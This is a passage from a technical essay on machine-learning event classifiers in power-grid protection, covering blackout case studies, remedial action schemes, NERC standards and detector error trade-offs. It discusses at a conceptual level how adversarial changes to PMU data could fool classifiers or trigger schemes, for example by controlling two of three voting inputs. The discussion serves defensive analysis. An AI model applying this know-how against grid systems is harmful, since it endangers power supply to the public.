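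After the team retrained the network on altered samples, only about 5 percent of attacks succeeded, even when the changes were much larger. However, the team used the same method to generate the attacks for training and testing. Niazazari and Livani argue that the original changes were small enough to escape ordinary bad-data checks, but they don't report testing them against such a check. Attacks that altered all three recording points worked considerably better than those that altered one or two.

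The recordings in this study lasted two cycles and ended before any relay had acted. The relays would clear a fault regardless of the classifier's label. But an operator who believed a wrong label could still make a mistake afterwards, for example by re-energising a faulted line, thinking that only a switching operation had disturbed it.

More recent work has moved towards voltage stability. *AI-Enhanced Resilience in Power Systems* (2025) considers white-box and black-box attacks on a neural network that assesses short-term voltage stability. *QSTAformer* (2025) examines a similar task with attackers who have full or limited knowledge, and shifts the PMU voltages by 1, 3 or 5 percent of their nominal value. It describes all three levels as within the normal error of PMUs, although the usual limit on a PMU's total error in steady conditions is only 1 percent. A false "stable" result could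 hide an approaching voltage collapse. But short-term voltage collapse takes seconds, so an operator might be unable to prevent it even with a correct warning.

Neither of the two event-classification studies measured what operators would do. Niazazari and Livani expect a fooled classifier to lead operators to wrong decisions. Ma, Basumallik and Eftekharnejad (2018), in *A PMU-based Multivariate Model for Classifying Power System Events*, cite the same concern as a reason to build a false-data detector. The assumption is reasonable, but a classifier's score can't show whether operators would make those wrong decisions.

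### Lost alarms in Ohio, August 2003

The evidence that operators' loss of awareness can bring down a grid comes from blackouts that did not involve fooled classifiers. According to the official inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled shortly after 14:14 on 14 August 2003. The control room operators saw no new alarms and assumed that nothing important had changed.

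Between 15:05 and 15:42, three of the utility's 345-kilovolt lines touched overgrown trees and tripped. The first was carrying 44 percent of its emergency rating, the second 88 percent and the third 93 percent. Relays cleared all three faults, but each loss moved more power onto the remaining lines. The Task Force's simulations show that after the first loss the grid no longer met the N-1 rule and operators needed to act. The second line tripped 26 minutes later, and the third almost 10 minutes after that. The blackout affected eight American states and Ontario. Spencer Abraham, then U.S. energy secretary, called it "largely preventable" but added that nothing could have stopped the cascade once the problem had grown to a certain size, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

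Correct information was available throughout. Apart from the alarms, FirstEnergy's control system generally continued to collect valid measurements and send them to its neighbours. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility called to ask about a line that had tripped and reclosed. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Calls from a nuclear power station and regional coordinators also did not change the operators' understanding of the grid.

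The utility's computer staff knew that two servers had failed, but they did not tell the operators. They restarted one server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, although the alarm software was still frozen. Better communication would have shortened the time the operators were unaware of the alarm failure, but NERC's analysis, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, finds that for at least 40 minutes the support staff could not have known about it either.

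A fooled classifier would also lead operators to think the grid was normal, but it would hide less from them. FirstEnergy lost every alarm at once, whereas an operator with a fooled event classifier would still receive alarms when breakers opened. Even working alarms might not have prevented the blackout, because FirstEnergy did not routinely calculate whether its grid could survive the next loss and had let trees grow into the space below its lines.

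The regional coordinator's experience is a reason to want an event classifier. Its operators received alarms for FirstEnergy's breakers, but they had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the alarms. A message that a line had been lost would have been far more useful. But if operators came to depend on such messages, an attacker who suppressed one could leave them with the same list of unexplained breaker operations.

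### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

In the blackout of mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, the operators saw the oscillations and responded to them. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, describes the sequence of events. It mentions shunt reactors several times; these are coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power.

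| Time | What happened on the grid | What the control room did |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | A 0.6-hertz oscillation lasted almost five minutes, with voltage swings of up to 30 kilovolts | Connected lines, cut exports to France by 800 MW, fixed the power on the direct-current link and disconnected reactors |
| 12:16 | The 0.6-hertz oscillation returned | Disconnected more reactors |
| 12:19 | A 0.2-hertz oscillation began, with swings of up to 28 kilovolts | Connected more lines and cut exports to France and Portugal further |
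| 12:22 | The voltage rose but stayed within limits | Began reconnecting reactors, then asked for a gas-fired plant that needed 90 minutes to start |
| 12:32:57 to 12:33:24 | Generators disconnected in a cascade as the voltage rose | Had no time to respond |

The damping of the 0.2-hertz oscillation fell from 20 percent at noon to 5 percent a few minutes later, so a swing took 11 seconds to halve instead of less than three. The control room's measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, because lines that carry less power absorb less reactive power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, lists this among many causes, along with renewable plants that did not adjust to the voltage and conventional plants that did not control it effectively. Spain's operators switched their reactors manually. When the final minute began,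 they had about 58 percent of the reactor capacity connected and no time to connect the rest.

Better oscillation detection during that half-hour would probably not have prevented the blackout. An earlier warning about voltage might have been more useful, since the voltage rose for ten minutes while remaining within its limits. According to Agora Energiewende, a German energy think tank, the same kind of 0.2-hertz oscillation appeared again on 1 May, with no reported loss of generation. The danger of an oscillation can therefore depend on the state of the grid.

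There may have been a chance to act earlier that morning. Red Eléctrica writes that at noon there was no sign of what would follow, but its later review found small 0.6-hertz disturbances from 10:30 onwards. It traces the main 0.6-hertz oscillation to a solar plant in Badajoz and considers a fault in the plant's controls the likely cause. If someone had recognised the pattern at 10:30, the plant's owner would have had an hour and a half to look for the fault. Red Eléctrica has an interest in this explanation because it blames someone else's equipment. ENTSO-E's panel, led by experts from two unaffected operators, found no single root cause and recommends better monitoring and detection of oscillations, among other measures.

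Part of the disturbance was hidden. Red Eléctrica estimates that around 12:22, small generators in the distribution networks, many of them on customers' own premises, had stopped producing nearly 700 MW. It had no direct measurements of these generators and saw only an unexplained rise in demand. A classifier could have drawn attention to that rise, but missing measurements, not an attacker, had hidden its cause.

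### What operators can still see

A disturbance large enough to endanger a grid normally shows up in many places. The Iberian oscillations affected voltages across Spain and the power flowing to France. EPRI's slides also show them in data from a sensor network associated with the University of Tennessee. An attacker who wanted to hide such an event from everyone would have to alter all of these measurements at once and consistently.

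Control centres already check for this kind of agreement with state estimation software, which calculates the voltages and angles that best fit all the measurements and flags any measurement that fits badly. This works because there are more measurements than unknowns. The simulated 118-bus grid in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) has 591 measurements for 235 unknowns. The study also looks for another weakness in forged data, since measurements generated by a neural network may lack the noise of real instruments.

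The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) points out that a change to grid data has to mislead the learned model, remain physically consistent enough to pass the conventional checks, and still produce the attacker's intended physical effect. In image recognition, the attacker only has to change the label. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in Transmission- and Distribution-level PMU Data* (2020) reports good results with several learned detectors for false synchrophasor data, tested on data from two PMU networks, although a learned detector could itself be attacked.

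A growing oscillation is especially hard to hide with small changes. In the example at the start of this section, the true swing after two minutes is 6.6 times its original size. To make it appear constant, the attacker would have to remove 85 percent of it from every altered signal, which a perturbation within normal instrument error cannot do. That share keeps rising as the oscillation grows.

However, an attacker may need to fool only the classifier. In tests by Bahwal and colleagues, two or three of the 95 PMUs were enough to do this, and the rest still reported accurate data. The operator is then protected only if a person or another system checks those measurements. State estimation may not help, because it normally describes the grid at a steady operating point, and the grid is not steady during an oscillation.

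Conventional displays may not show an oscillation either. The Task Force's report describes control centres exchanging data every two to four seconds. A display that reads a line's flow every four seconds would sample a 0.25-hertz swing at nearly the same point in each cycle, so the operator would see an almost steady flow. Conventional displays are a good safeguard for a tripped line or a lost generator, but the synchrophasor software may be the only safeguard for an oscillation.

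The Ohio blackout also shows that operators may not use information that contradicts their alarms. FirstEnergy's operators had correct data on other screens and received several calls from people who could see the problem, but they trusted the quiet alarm display instead. NERC's principle that the operator should have the final input offers little protection if the operator sees no reason to look further.

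The danger therefore depends largely on what a utility does with its existing alarms after it installs a classifier. If the classifier only adds a message above the ordinary alarm list, an operator has the same information as before when the classifier misses an event. If it suppresses alarms it labels unimportant, which is the obvious way to deal with dozens of them in a storm, a wrong output can remove a warning the operator would otherwise have received.

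### False alarms and trust

An attacker can also make a classifier report a disturbance that does not exist. Operators usually have time to check such a report, but they have reason to hurry if it describes a growing oscillation. An oscillation that doubles every 44 seconds would grow more than sixfold during a two-minute check.

The standard response to an oscillation can do harm if the alarm is false. In Spain, operators took measures that included connecting lines and reducing exports to France by a total of 1,300 MW, which raised the voltage. The measures were justified because the oscillations were real. If a false alarm had prompted them on a day when the voltage was already high, they would have used up part of the remaining margin for no benefit. No study appears to have tested this scenario, and an operator might well notice that the reported swings were missing from the flow to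 France.

Repeated false alarms can do a different kind of damage by making people trust the classifier less. Suppose a dangerous oscillation occurs once a month and the classifier gives one false alarm a day. About 1 alarm in 31 is then real. If an attacker adds ten more false alarms a day, the proportion falls to about 1 in 330. An operator who has investigated hundreds of false alarms is likely to respond more slowly to the next alarm, and a manager may raise the threshold or turn the alarm off.

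Choosing the threshold is difficult even without an attacker. Red Eléctrica's review of the morning of the blackout found three 0.2-hertz oscillations before noon, with voltage swings of 4 to 7 kilovolts, none of which affected the grid. An alarm for each would have been accurate but of little use. The oscillations that required action were at least four times as large.

Human-factors researchers note that people may rely on a machine when they should not, or reject it when it is right. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) discuss both risks in grid control rooms in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*. FirstEnergy's operators relied too heavily on a machine when they trusted a silent alarm system over a neighbouring utility's telephone call. Frequent false alarms encourage operators to dismiss correct warnings.

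Wenskovitch and colleagues also designed a way to measure how an operator works with a learned adviser. In a simulated grid, a neural network recommends actions that would prevent overloads if a piece of equipment failed. The researchers record how long the participant takes to carry out a plan, how much the plan changes the grid, and the total amount by which equipment across the grid still exceeds its operating limits. A chest sensor measures heart rate variability, which tends to fall as mental workload rises, and questionnaires cover trust and effort.

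The trial's method is more useful here than its findings, because it had only one pilot participant, the adviser was at an early stage of development, and it did not study deliberately false advice. Researchers could still use the same setup to measure what the attack studies leave out. They could show operators a mix of correct, missing and false event labels, and record how long the operators took to notice an error and what they switched in the meantime.

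Until someone does this, the effect of false alarms on grid operators remains a plausible guess. An attacker who relied on it would also risk detection, because each false alarm gives engineers another chance to compare the classifier's data with other measurements. A sudden rise from one false alarm a day to eleven would give them a good reason to do so.

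## When a classifier feeds a remedial action scheme

If an event classifier's label went straight to a remedial action scheme (RAS) instead of an operator's screen, the scheme could disconnect several generators before anyone checked the label. The four views of fooled classifiers first differ on whether labels trigger such automatic action. If they do not, the sceptic is right about these schemes, and a wrong label is mostly a problem for the control room. If they do, one wrong label could disconnect far more than a single line, or leave a region without a response its planners relied on.

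The remedial action scheme at the Jim Bridger coal-fired power station in Wyoming monitors critical parts of the transmission system across four states, according to *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation* (2021). The station has four 530-megawatt units and sends most of its output west over three lines. Miller, Schloss and colleagues (2009) explain in *PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS* that the scheme lets operators send more power through the existing lines than the N-1 rule would otherwise allow.

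### From arming to tripping

A scheme first arms, or gets ready to act, when the grid is in a state where a particular loss would be dangerous. NERC's *PRC-012-2*, the standard for these schemes in force in the United States since 2021, gives the example of a scheme that arms when the combined flow on two lines exceeds 500 MW. Below that level, the grid can lose a line without any special response. Some schemes arm automatically, and operators arm others by hand.

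An armed scheme then monitors for its trigger, often the opening of a line. Schemes most commonly detect the opening through a contact in the circuit breaker that moves with the breaker's mechanism. They may also check that the line's current has fallen almost to zero. Other schemes respond to a condition, such as a voltage or angle crossing a limit, whatever caused it.

Next, the scheme chooses what to disconnect. Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories' *Idaho Power RAS A Dynamic Remedial Action Case Study* describes an old scheme with only two outputs, a "Level 1" or a "Level 2" trip. It used only local inputs, and staff had to adjust it by hand. Its replacement has arming calculations and action tables. An action table lists in advance what to disconnect for each event, so the scheme only has to look up the right row when the event occurs. Finally, the scheme sends trip commands to the breakers.

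An event classifier would fit most naturally at the trigger, where its label would select the row. Errors at the other steps have different effects:

| Step | False event | Missed event | Wrong event type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arming | The scheme is ready to act when no action is needed, but does nothing until a trigger arrives | The scheme ignores a real trigger | The scheme prepares for the wrong loss or arms too much or too little generation |
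| Detecting the trigger | An armed scheme sheds generation or load needlessly | The scheme does nothing | The scheme looks up the wrong row |
| Choosing the action | The scheme selects generators to trip when none should trip | The scheme selects nothing | The scheme selects the wrong generators or the wrong amount |
| Carrying it out | A breaker receives a trip command that the scheme never chose | The command does not arrive | The command reaches the wrong breaker |

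Arming gives some protection, because a false "line lost" label has no effect on an unarmed scheme. But schemes arm when flows are high, so an attacker who can falsify only the trigger may just have to wait until then.

### Shedding 500 megawatts

NERC describes a power station connected to a load centre by two lines, neither of which can carry the station's full output alone. Suppose the station has three 500 MW units running at full output and each line has a limit of 1,000 MW. Each line normally carries 750 MW. If one line opens, the other would have to carry 1,500 MW, so the scheme must trip one unit.

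| What the scheme does | Power on each line in service | Generation lost at once | Total lost if the overloaded line also opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips one unit after a line is lost, as intended | 1,000 MW | 500 MW | No overload |
| Trips one unit although both lines are in service | 500 MW | 500 MW | No overload |
| Trips nothing after a line is lost | 1,500 MW | None | 1,500 MW |
| Trips 500 MW at a different station after a line is lost | 1,500 MW | 500 MW | 2,000 MW |

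The needless trip is the mildest of the three errors here. The grid loses one large unit, as it sometimes does through ordinary breakdowns, and other generators make up the difference. Their governors, which control the flow of steam or water to the turbines, respond to the falling frequency within seconds. Operators then call on reserves over the following minutes. The frequency settles lower by roughly:

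drop in frequency = lost generation / β

Here β is the grid's frequency response, the extra power it supplies for each hertz of drop. In a large grid with a β of 10,000 MW per hertz, losing 500 MW lowers the frequency by 0.05 hertz. In a small grid with a β of 1,000, the same loss lowers it by 0.5 hertz, from 60 to 59.5. North American grids commonly start underfrequency load shedding at around that level, automatically disconnecting customers to save the rest of the grid. The same false label could therefore cause a power cut in the small grid but go almost unnoticed in the large one.

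If the scheme trips nothing, the outcome depends on why the line has its limit. If the limit is there to prevent overheating, operators may have several minutes to lower the station's output. If it is there to keep the generators in step, they have no time at all. Suppose each line can transfer at most 1,400 MW, whatever the angle θ between the voltages at its ends. Then:

with both lines: sin θ = 1,500 / 2,800, so θ = 32°

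with one line and one unit tripped: sin θ = 1,000 / 1,400, so θ = 46°

with one line and no unit tripped: sin θ = 1,500 / 1,400, which is impossible

In the last case, the line cannot carry the station's power at any angle, so the rotors keep speeding up. If the units are treated as one machine with an inertia constant of 5 seconds, the equal-area method gives the scheme about 0.37 seconds to disconnect a unit. A short circuit on the line just before it opened would leave less time. If the scheme is too late, the units' own protection should disconnect them as they fall out of step, and the grid loses all 1,500 MW. Disconnecting the units limits the damage to them, but the reserves have to replace three times as much power.

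Tripping the wrong station is the worst error in the example, because it leaves the original problem in place and adds a second one. It can also make the overload worse. If the remote units had any spare capacity, their governors would respond to the lower frequency by raising output, which would push more power down the overloaded line.

### Southern California, September 2011

A remedial action scheme shed generation in the wrong place during the blackout of 8 September 2011, which cut off about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission in the United States, investigated the blackout with NERC (FERC and NERC, 2012). The disturbance began when a 500-kilovolt line tripped. The line had tripped several times before without causing a wider outage, but this time power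 moved onto weaker routes, and equipment there began to trip.

Within ten minutes, San Diego depended on five lines from the Los Angeles area, known together as Path 44. A separate automatic scheme at the San Onofre nuclear power station would disconnect all five if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amperes for long enough.

| Time | Event | Current on Path 44 |
|---|---|---|
| 15:37:55 | A line further east opened | 8,400 amperes |
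| 15:37:58 | A RAS tripped 432 MW of generation in Mexico | 9,500 amperes |
| 15:38:02 | The same RAS opened a line called the S Line | 8,700 amperes |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme cut Path 44 | None |
| 15:38:38 | San Diego, Yuma and northern Baja California had lost power | None |

The RAS was meant to protect a transformer in the neighbouring Imperial Irrigation District from overload, but the transformer was carrying only 38 percent of its normal rating at the time. San Diego was relying on the generators that the RAS tripped, and had to draw the missing power through Path 44.

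FERC and NERC simulated what would have happened if the RAS had taken only one of its two actions, opening the S Line but leaving the generators running. The current on Path 44 would have settled at about 7,730 amperes, below the San Onofre scheme's threshold, and San Diego and Yuma would probably have kept their power. Taking neither action would not have been enough, because the current would have stayed above 8,000 amperes.

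Underfrequency load shedding, the last line of defence, also failed. It disconnected more than 3,000 MW of customer load in San Diego and about 500 MW in Mexico. But some 590 MW of generation in Mexico also tripped, which more than cancelled the relief there, and the isolated area collapsed within 17 seconds. Emergency load shedding is therefore not a dependable remedy for a scheme's mistake, especially in an isolated area.

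The RAS tripped when the flow reached its settings, as its designers intended, and nobody had falsified any data. However, the Imperial Irrigation District had not studied how the scheme would interact with its own protection systems. The case is good evidence that a wrong response can turn a serious disturbance into a blackout, but it does not help estimate how often a fooled classifier would cause one.

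The same investigation also considered a needless operation, simulating the loss of Path 44 with no other equipment out of service. The loss could black out San Diego whenever load there exceeded about 3,500 MW, as it had for 851 hours in 2010, nearly 10 percent of the year. These figures describe the grid of that time, but they show that a scheme's false operation can have worse effects than an ordinary loss of generation.

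### Learned models in schemes today

No public description of a working scheme appears to include a learned event classifier. The detectors NERC lists are breaker contacts, protective relays and measurements such as current, voltage, power, angle and frequency. The decision logic may run on a personal computer, which could also run a learned model, but NERC does not mention such a model.

Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest, pioneered the use of PMU data to activate a remedial action scheme, according to *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in Transmission- and Distribution-level PMU Data*. The paper includes no test of its prediction that an attack on those PMUs would make the scheme inoperable. A scheme that uses PMU data does not necessarily use a classifier. It can, for example, trip a generator when a phase angle passes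 a fixed limit.

TRAST, a tool from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), may be the closest thing to a learned model in practical use. Engineers usually choose a remedial action scheme's settings from offline studies, and PNNL argues that this makes the settings too conservative, so schemes trip generators unnecessarily. TRAST runs many simulations and uses machine learning to predict the coefficients for a scheme's settings. PNNL worked on it with PacifiCorp and Idaho Power. PNNL's *TRAST, Preventative Measures for Real-World Reliability* offers the tool for licensing but does not mention either utility using it. Even in service, TRAST would help set a scheme's arming levels rather than recognise events as they happen, so an attacker would have to corrupt the data behind the settings well in advance.

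Other work remains at the research stage, including decision trees that detect anomalies in the PMU data a scheme receives and deep networks that select corrective actions in simulated grids. The sceptic's argument is therefore strong for present-day schemes, but public information is incomplete. NERC requires regional coordinators to keep a database of every scheme. Its compulsory entries cover the events, the actions and the reason for the scheme but not the method of detection, so a learned classifier could be in service without being recorded there.

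Centralising remedial action schemes could make a classifier more attractive and more dangerous. PAC World's *How SCE is Revolutionizing Grid Stability with Centralized Remedial Action Schemes (CRAS)* reports that Southern California Edison prefers one central scheme to many separate ones, partly because it can avoid excessive tripping of generators and customers. A learned model might handle the central scheme's many inputs well, but one wrong label could affect generators across the whole region.

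### The single-component test

PRC-012-2 replaced older standards, some of which FERC had found unenforceable because they left too much for regional bodies to fill in (Henneberg and Erwin, *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*). FERC approved the current version in *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017).

Under the standard, planners must evaluate each scheme at least once every five years. If any single component malfunctions and makes the scheme operate when it should not, the grid must remain stable, avoid cascading outages and stay within its equipment and voltage limits. If a single component fails when the scheme should operate, the grid must still meet the performance requirements for that event.

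The test for needless operation covers only a malfunction of one component, so it excludes independent false readings from two sensors at once. But if both readings passed through one communication device, a malfunction of that device could falsify them together, and the test might cover the result. The regional coordinator makes the final decision on what counts as a component. An earlier version of the standard, which never became enforceable, did not limit the test to malfunctions of one component.

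This rule is hard to apply to a fooled classifier. The computer that runs the classifier is a component, but it has not malfunctioned if it correctly calculates the model's output from false inputs. A cautious reviewer could still treat a wrong label as a component failure and ask what the scheme would do.

For protection against an attack, how a scheme passes the test matters more than whether it passes. Its owner can show that the grid would withstand a needless operation of the entire scheme. That result also covers an operation caused by an attack, at least under the grid conditions that the planners studied. Alternatively, the owner can prevent any one component from triggering the scheme, for example by requiring two of three inputs to agree. This makes an accidental operation very unlikely, but an attacker who controls two inputs can trigger the scheme every time.

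Duplicated equipment is similarly weak against deliberate errors. When three processors vote, two working ones can outvote a broken one, but three copies of the same classifier, fed the same altered data, will give the same wrong label. The standard also requires a functional test at least every six years, using known grid states and expected results, but it does not mention adversarial perturbations.

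Schemes with a "limited impact" are exempt from the single-component tests because, by definition, neither their operation nor their failure can contribute to a cascade or instability. The standard initially accepted WECC's class of Local Area Protection Schemes as having limited impact. WECC had placed the scheme that tripped the Mexican generators in 2011 in that class, so nobody reviewed it periodically. WECC's criteria, as NERC quotes them, consider only the effects of a scheme failing to operate, but the 2011 scheme did harm by operating. Planners must now check every five years that a limited-impact scheme still meets the stricter definition, so a similar scheme should be harder to overlook.

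A utility that added a learned classifier to an existing scheme would need approval first, because the standard treats a change of logic as a modification. The standard does not mention retraining. A utility might argue that retraining is like changing only a threshold, such as arming at 450 MW instead of 500, which needs no new approval. That argument would be weak, because retraining can change a model's response to any input.

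### Confirming the trigger

A scheme can avoid many false operations by requiring independent confirmation. In the 500 MW example, the scheme could trip a generator only if the classifier detects a line opening in the synchrophasor data and a contact in that line's breaker also shows that the breaker is open. An attacker who altered only the synchrophasor data could then no longer cause a needless trip. The check would also catch many wrong event types, because the contact belongs to one particular line. It would not help when the classifier misses an event, and a broken contact would add another way for the scheme to miss a real one.

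The two signals arrive in parallel, so the delay is usually smaller than it first appears:

added delay = the later arrival time − the classifier's arrival time

Suppose the classifier needs 0.15 seconds and the generator's breaker takes 0.05 seconds to open. To trip the generator within 0.37 seconds of the line's loss, the scheme must receive confirmation within 0.32 seconds, less the time it takes to send the command.

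| Independent check | Typical arrival after the line opens | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker contact or loss of line current, over a fast link | 0.02 to 0.05 s | None |
| Five readings from a separate PMU, at 30 a second | About 0.2 s | About 0.05 s |
| Ordinary control-room telemetry | 2 to 4 s | Up to 3.85 s |

The first two checks are fast enough to keep the generators in step. Telemetry is much too slow for that, but it would be fast enough for a line that takes minutes to overheat. Faster schemes leave less time for checks. Miller and colleagues describe the Jim Bridger scheme as "subcycle", meaning it acts in less than a sixtieth of a second. Waiting for even one reading from a PMU that reports 30 times a second could take twice that long.

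Confirmation from a second meter would not have prevented the mistake in 2011, because the flow that triggered the RAS was real and any accurate meter would have shown the same flow. A check on the transformer the scheme was protecting might have helped, because it would have shown that the transformer was in no danger.

A breaker contact signals a lost line so simply and quickly that a utility may have little reason to use a classifier for it. A classifier is more useful for events that no single contact can reveal, such as a growing oscillation or an approaching voltage collapse. These events are also harder to confirm, and the check has to come from measurements elsewhere in the grid, over a separate communication path.

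## Whether guarding against one error invites the other

A remedial action scheme that waits for a second signal avoids some false operations, but it fails to act if that signal never arrives. Relay settings involve the same trade-off. Pond and colleagues describe utilities that make relays more sensitive after a missed fault and less sensitive after a needless trip. With defences like these, a step against false trips makes masked faults more likely, so engineers have to choose which error to guard against more. Some other defences reduce both errors, but they need more equipment or time.

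### The cost of each error sets the threshold

Suppose a detector gives the probability p that a line has a fault. Let F be the cost of a false trip and M the cost of a missed fault, including damaged equipment and the chance that generators fall out of step. Tripping has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because it is a mistake only if there is no fault. Not tripping has an expected cost of pM. Tripping is therefore the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or:

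p > F / (F + M)

If a missed fault costs 50 times as much as a false trip, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent. The factor of 50 is only an illustration, and both costs change with the state of the grid:

| State of the grid | F | M | Trip when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light load, with lines to spare | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Heavy load | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| One more lost line would cause a blackout | 50 | 50 | 50% |
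| Either one more lost line or a slowly cleared fault would cause a blackout | 50 | 500 | 9% |

The last row shows that a strained grid calls for more caution about tripping only if strain raises F by a larger factor than M. Engineers often assume that a strained grid calls for more caution in general.

Two blackouts in 2003 are good examples of F rising. *Methodology for a Security-Dependability Adaptive Protection Scheme based on Data Mining* (Bernabeu, 2009) reports that automatic reclosing could not restore important lines in the Italian blackout because the angle across them was about 42 degrees, above the usual limit of 30. In the North American blackout, distance relays tripped needlessly 14 times because heavy load looked like a distant fault. Some regions responded by removing the relays' longest-reaching setting from lines of 230 kilovolts and above. That stops the setting from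 tripping on heavy load, but it also removes a layer of backup for faults on the next line.

The rule works only if p takes into account how rare faults are:

odds of a fault after measuring = odds before measuring × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a fault produces such measurements than healthy operation does. If one window in a million contains a fault, reaching odds of 1 to 50 takes a likelihood ratio of 20,000, so even a 2 percent threshold requires strong evidence. A model trained on data in which a quarter of the windows contain faults will greatly overstate p in service unless engineers correct for the difference in fault rates. Without that correction, an output of 99.8 percent would correspond to a true probability of only about 0.15 percent.

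### Four detectors under one false-trip ceiling

The best measurements of this trade-off for learned detectors use the 9,022 simulated faults from the first section, which *PROTECT-90* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) released as a public dataset. Each one-second recording contains one short circuit and the currents and voltages at eight relay locations. The team varied the load, line length and fault resistance, and favoured weak power sources to represent grids with more inverters.

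In their assessment of fault detectors, Oelhaf and colleagues used these recordings to compare three learned models with a simple conventional detector that responds to unbalanced currents. The gradient-boosted tree and the logistic regression received 304 quantities calculated from the waveforms, while a convolutional network received the waveforms themselves. The team tested every model on recordings it had not trained on. It set each threshold on separate validation data, allowing at most one false indication per 1,000 healthy windows:

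| Detector | Healthy windows flagged | First window of a fault missed | Later fault windows missed | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted tree | 0.079% | 2.1% | 0.007% | 1.3 ms |
| Convolutional network | 0.078% | 10.8% | 0.008% | 1.5 ms |
| Logistic regression | 0.092% | 29.3% | 1.99% | 1.8 ms |
| Unbalanced-current detector | 0.089% | 99.97% | 38.3% | 10.2 ms |

The false-trip rates are nearly equal, so replacing the logistic regression with the tree would remove almost all of the missed windows without adding false trips. The trade-off therefore depends on the model, and a better model makes it less severe. The last row does not show that learned models outperform real relays, because the conventional detector can hardly detect a balanced fault on all three conductors, while a real relay combines several methods.

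A missed window is also less serious than a missed fault. Both the tree and the network took at most 40 milliseconds to flag each fault that the team could time. They occasionally lost a fault after detecting it, but only for a few milliseconds. In the worst cases, the logistic regression lost a fault for almost half a second.

Within one model, the exchange is steep. Oelhaf and colleagues tightened the ceiling on false trips a hundredfold:

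| Ceiling on healthy windows flagged | Tree: fault windows missed | Network: fault windows missed | Tree: recordings with a false report after the fault | Network: recordings with a false report after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.007% | 0.008% | 11.3% | 12.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.195% | 0.039% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.575% | 3.128% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The tree missed more than 200 times as many windows under the strictest ceiling on false indications as under the loosest, and the network nearly 400 times as many. The better classifier also depends on the ceiling. The network missed far fewer windows than the tree at 1 in 10,000 but twice as many at 1 in 100,000. The figures for the strictest ceiling are imprecise because it allowed only three false indications among the about 320,000 healthy windows in the validation data.

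At the loosest ceiling, the four detectors flagged only 0.12 to 0.16 percent of the windows after the fault had cleared, yet this was enough to put a false report in 11 to 19 percent of recordings. Each recording gives a detector many chances to err. The published figures imply about 160 such windows per recording. If the tree's errors, at 0.138 percent of windows, were independent, the share of recordings with at least one would be:

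1 − (1 − 0.00138)¹⁶⁰ ≈ 20%

The actual share was 11.3 percent because the errors cluster. Neighbouring windows share seven eighths of their data, so one leftover disturbance can affect several in a row. An affected recording contained about two false windows on average. If most clusters are that short, requiring three positive windows in a row would remove many false reports and delay the trip by only 5 milliseconds. Since the tree and the network rarely missed consecutive windows of a real fault, the filter's main drawback would be this delay. Oelhaf and colleagues suggest such a filter but have not tested it.

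The first section noted limits such as ideal measurements and "trips" that opened no breaker. The tests also included no attacks on the detectors, and every healthy window came from just before or after a fault, not from an independent disturbance. *Fault Inception Detection in Real-World Disturbance Data for Power System Protection* (2026) points out that field recordings contain switching, transformer energisation and saturation, which can hide a fault or imitate one. The detectors received perfectly synchronised data from all eight locations, which an ordinary line relay does not have. No fault had a resistance above 10 ohms, although a fault through a tree or dry soil can have far more.

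Judging by the thresholds, a strict ceiling would help an attacker hide faults. The tree's threshold rose from 0.137 to 0.998 as the ceiling tightened. At 0.998, the tree misses a fault that scores 0.99 even without an attack, and a small alteration could hide one that scores 0.999. To cause a false trip, an attacker would have to raise a healthy window's score much further than when the threshold was 0.137.

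### Three relays and a vote

Voting can reduce both errors. Suppose three independent relays each trip falsely in 1 percent of healthy cases and miss 1 percent of faults. If any one of them can open the breaker:

false trips = 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%

misses = 0.01³ = 0.0001%

If two of the three must agree, both error rates are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

A single relay would make each error 1 percent of the time, so the two-of-three vote makes both false trips and missed faults more than 30 times rarer.

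Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues (2011) point out in *Line Protection* that a fully redundant vote needs three relays with similar sensitivity and three sets of instrument transformers, direct-current supplies and communication channels. They work for a relay manufacturer and are sceptical of switching entirely to voting. They cite a study of more than 1,400 relay operations at one utility, in which 79 were misoperations and false trips outnumbered failures to trip by about five to one. Only one of the 79 was an unexplained relay failure.

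Engineers who want voting often cite that five-to-one ratio, but if a failure to trip does 50 times as much harm as a false trip, failures to trip still do more harm in total. The ratio also doesn't show whether voting would have helped, because a vote corrects only errors that the relays do not share. According to Schweitzer and colleagues, the most frequent shared failures come from wrong settings and design errors, which using a second manufacturer's relay does not prevent. Two manufacturers may even use the same internal components. If a tenth of each relay's errors have a cause that affects all three relays at once, the two-of-three error rate rises from 0.03 to about 0.12 percent, and most of the remaining errors come from the shared cause.

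An attacker can create a shared cause deliberately by altering measurements that all three relays use, and no voting rule helps if the change fools them all. With separate inputs, the rule determines how many of them the attacker needs:

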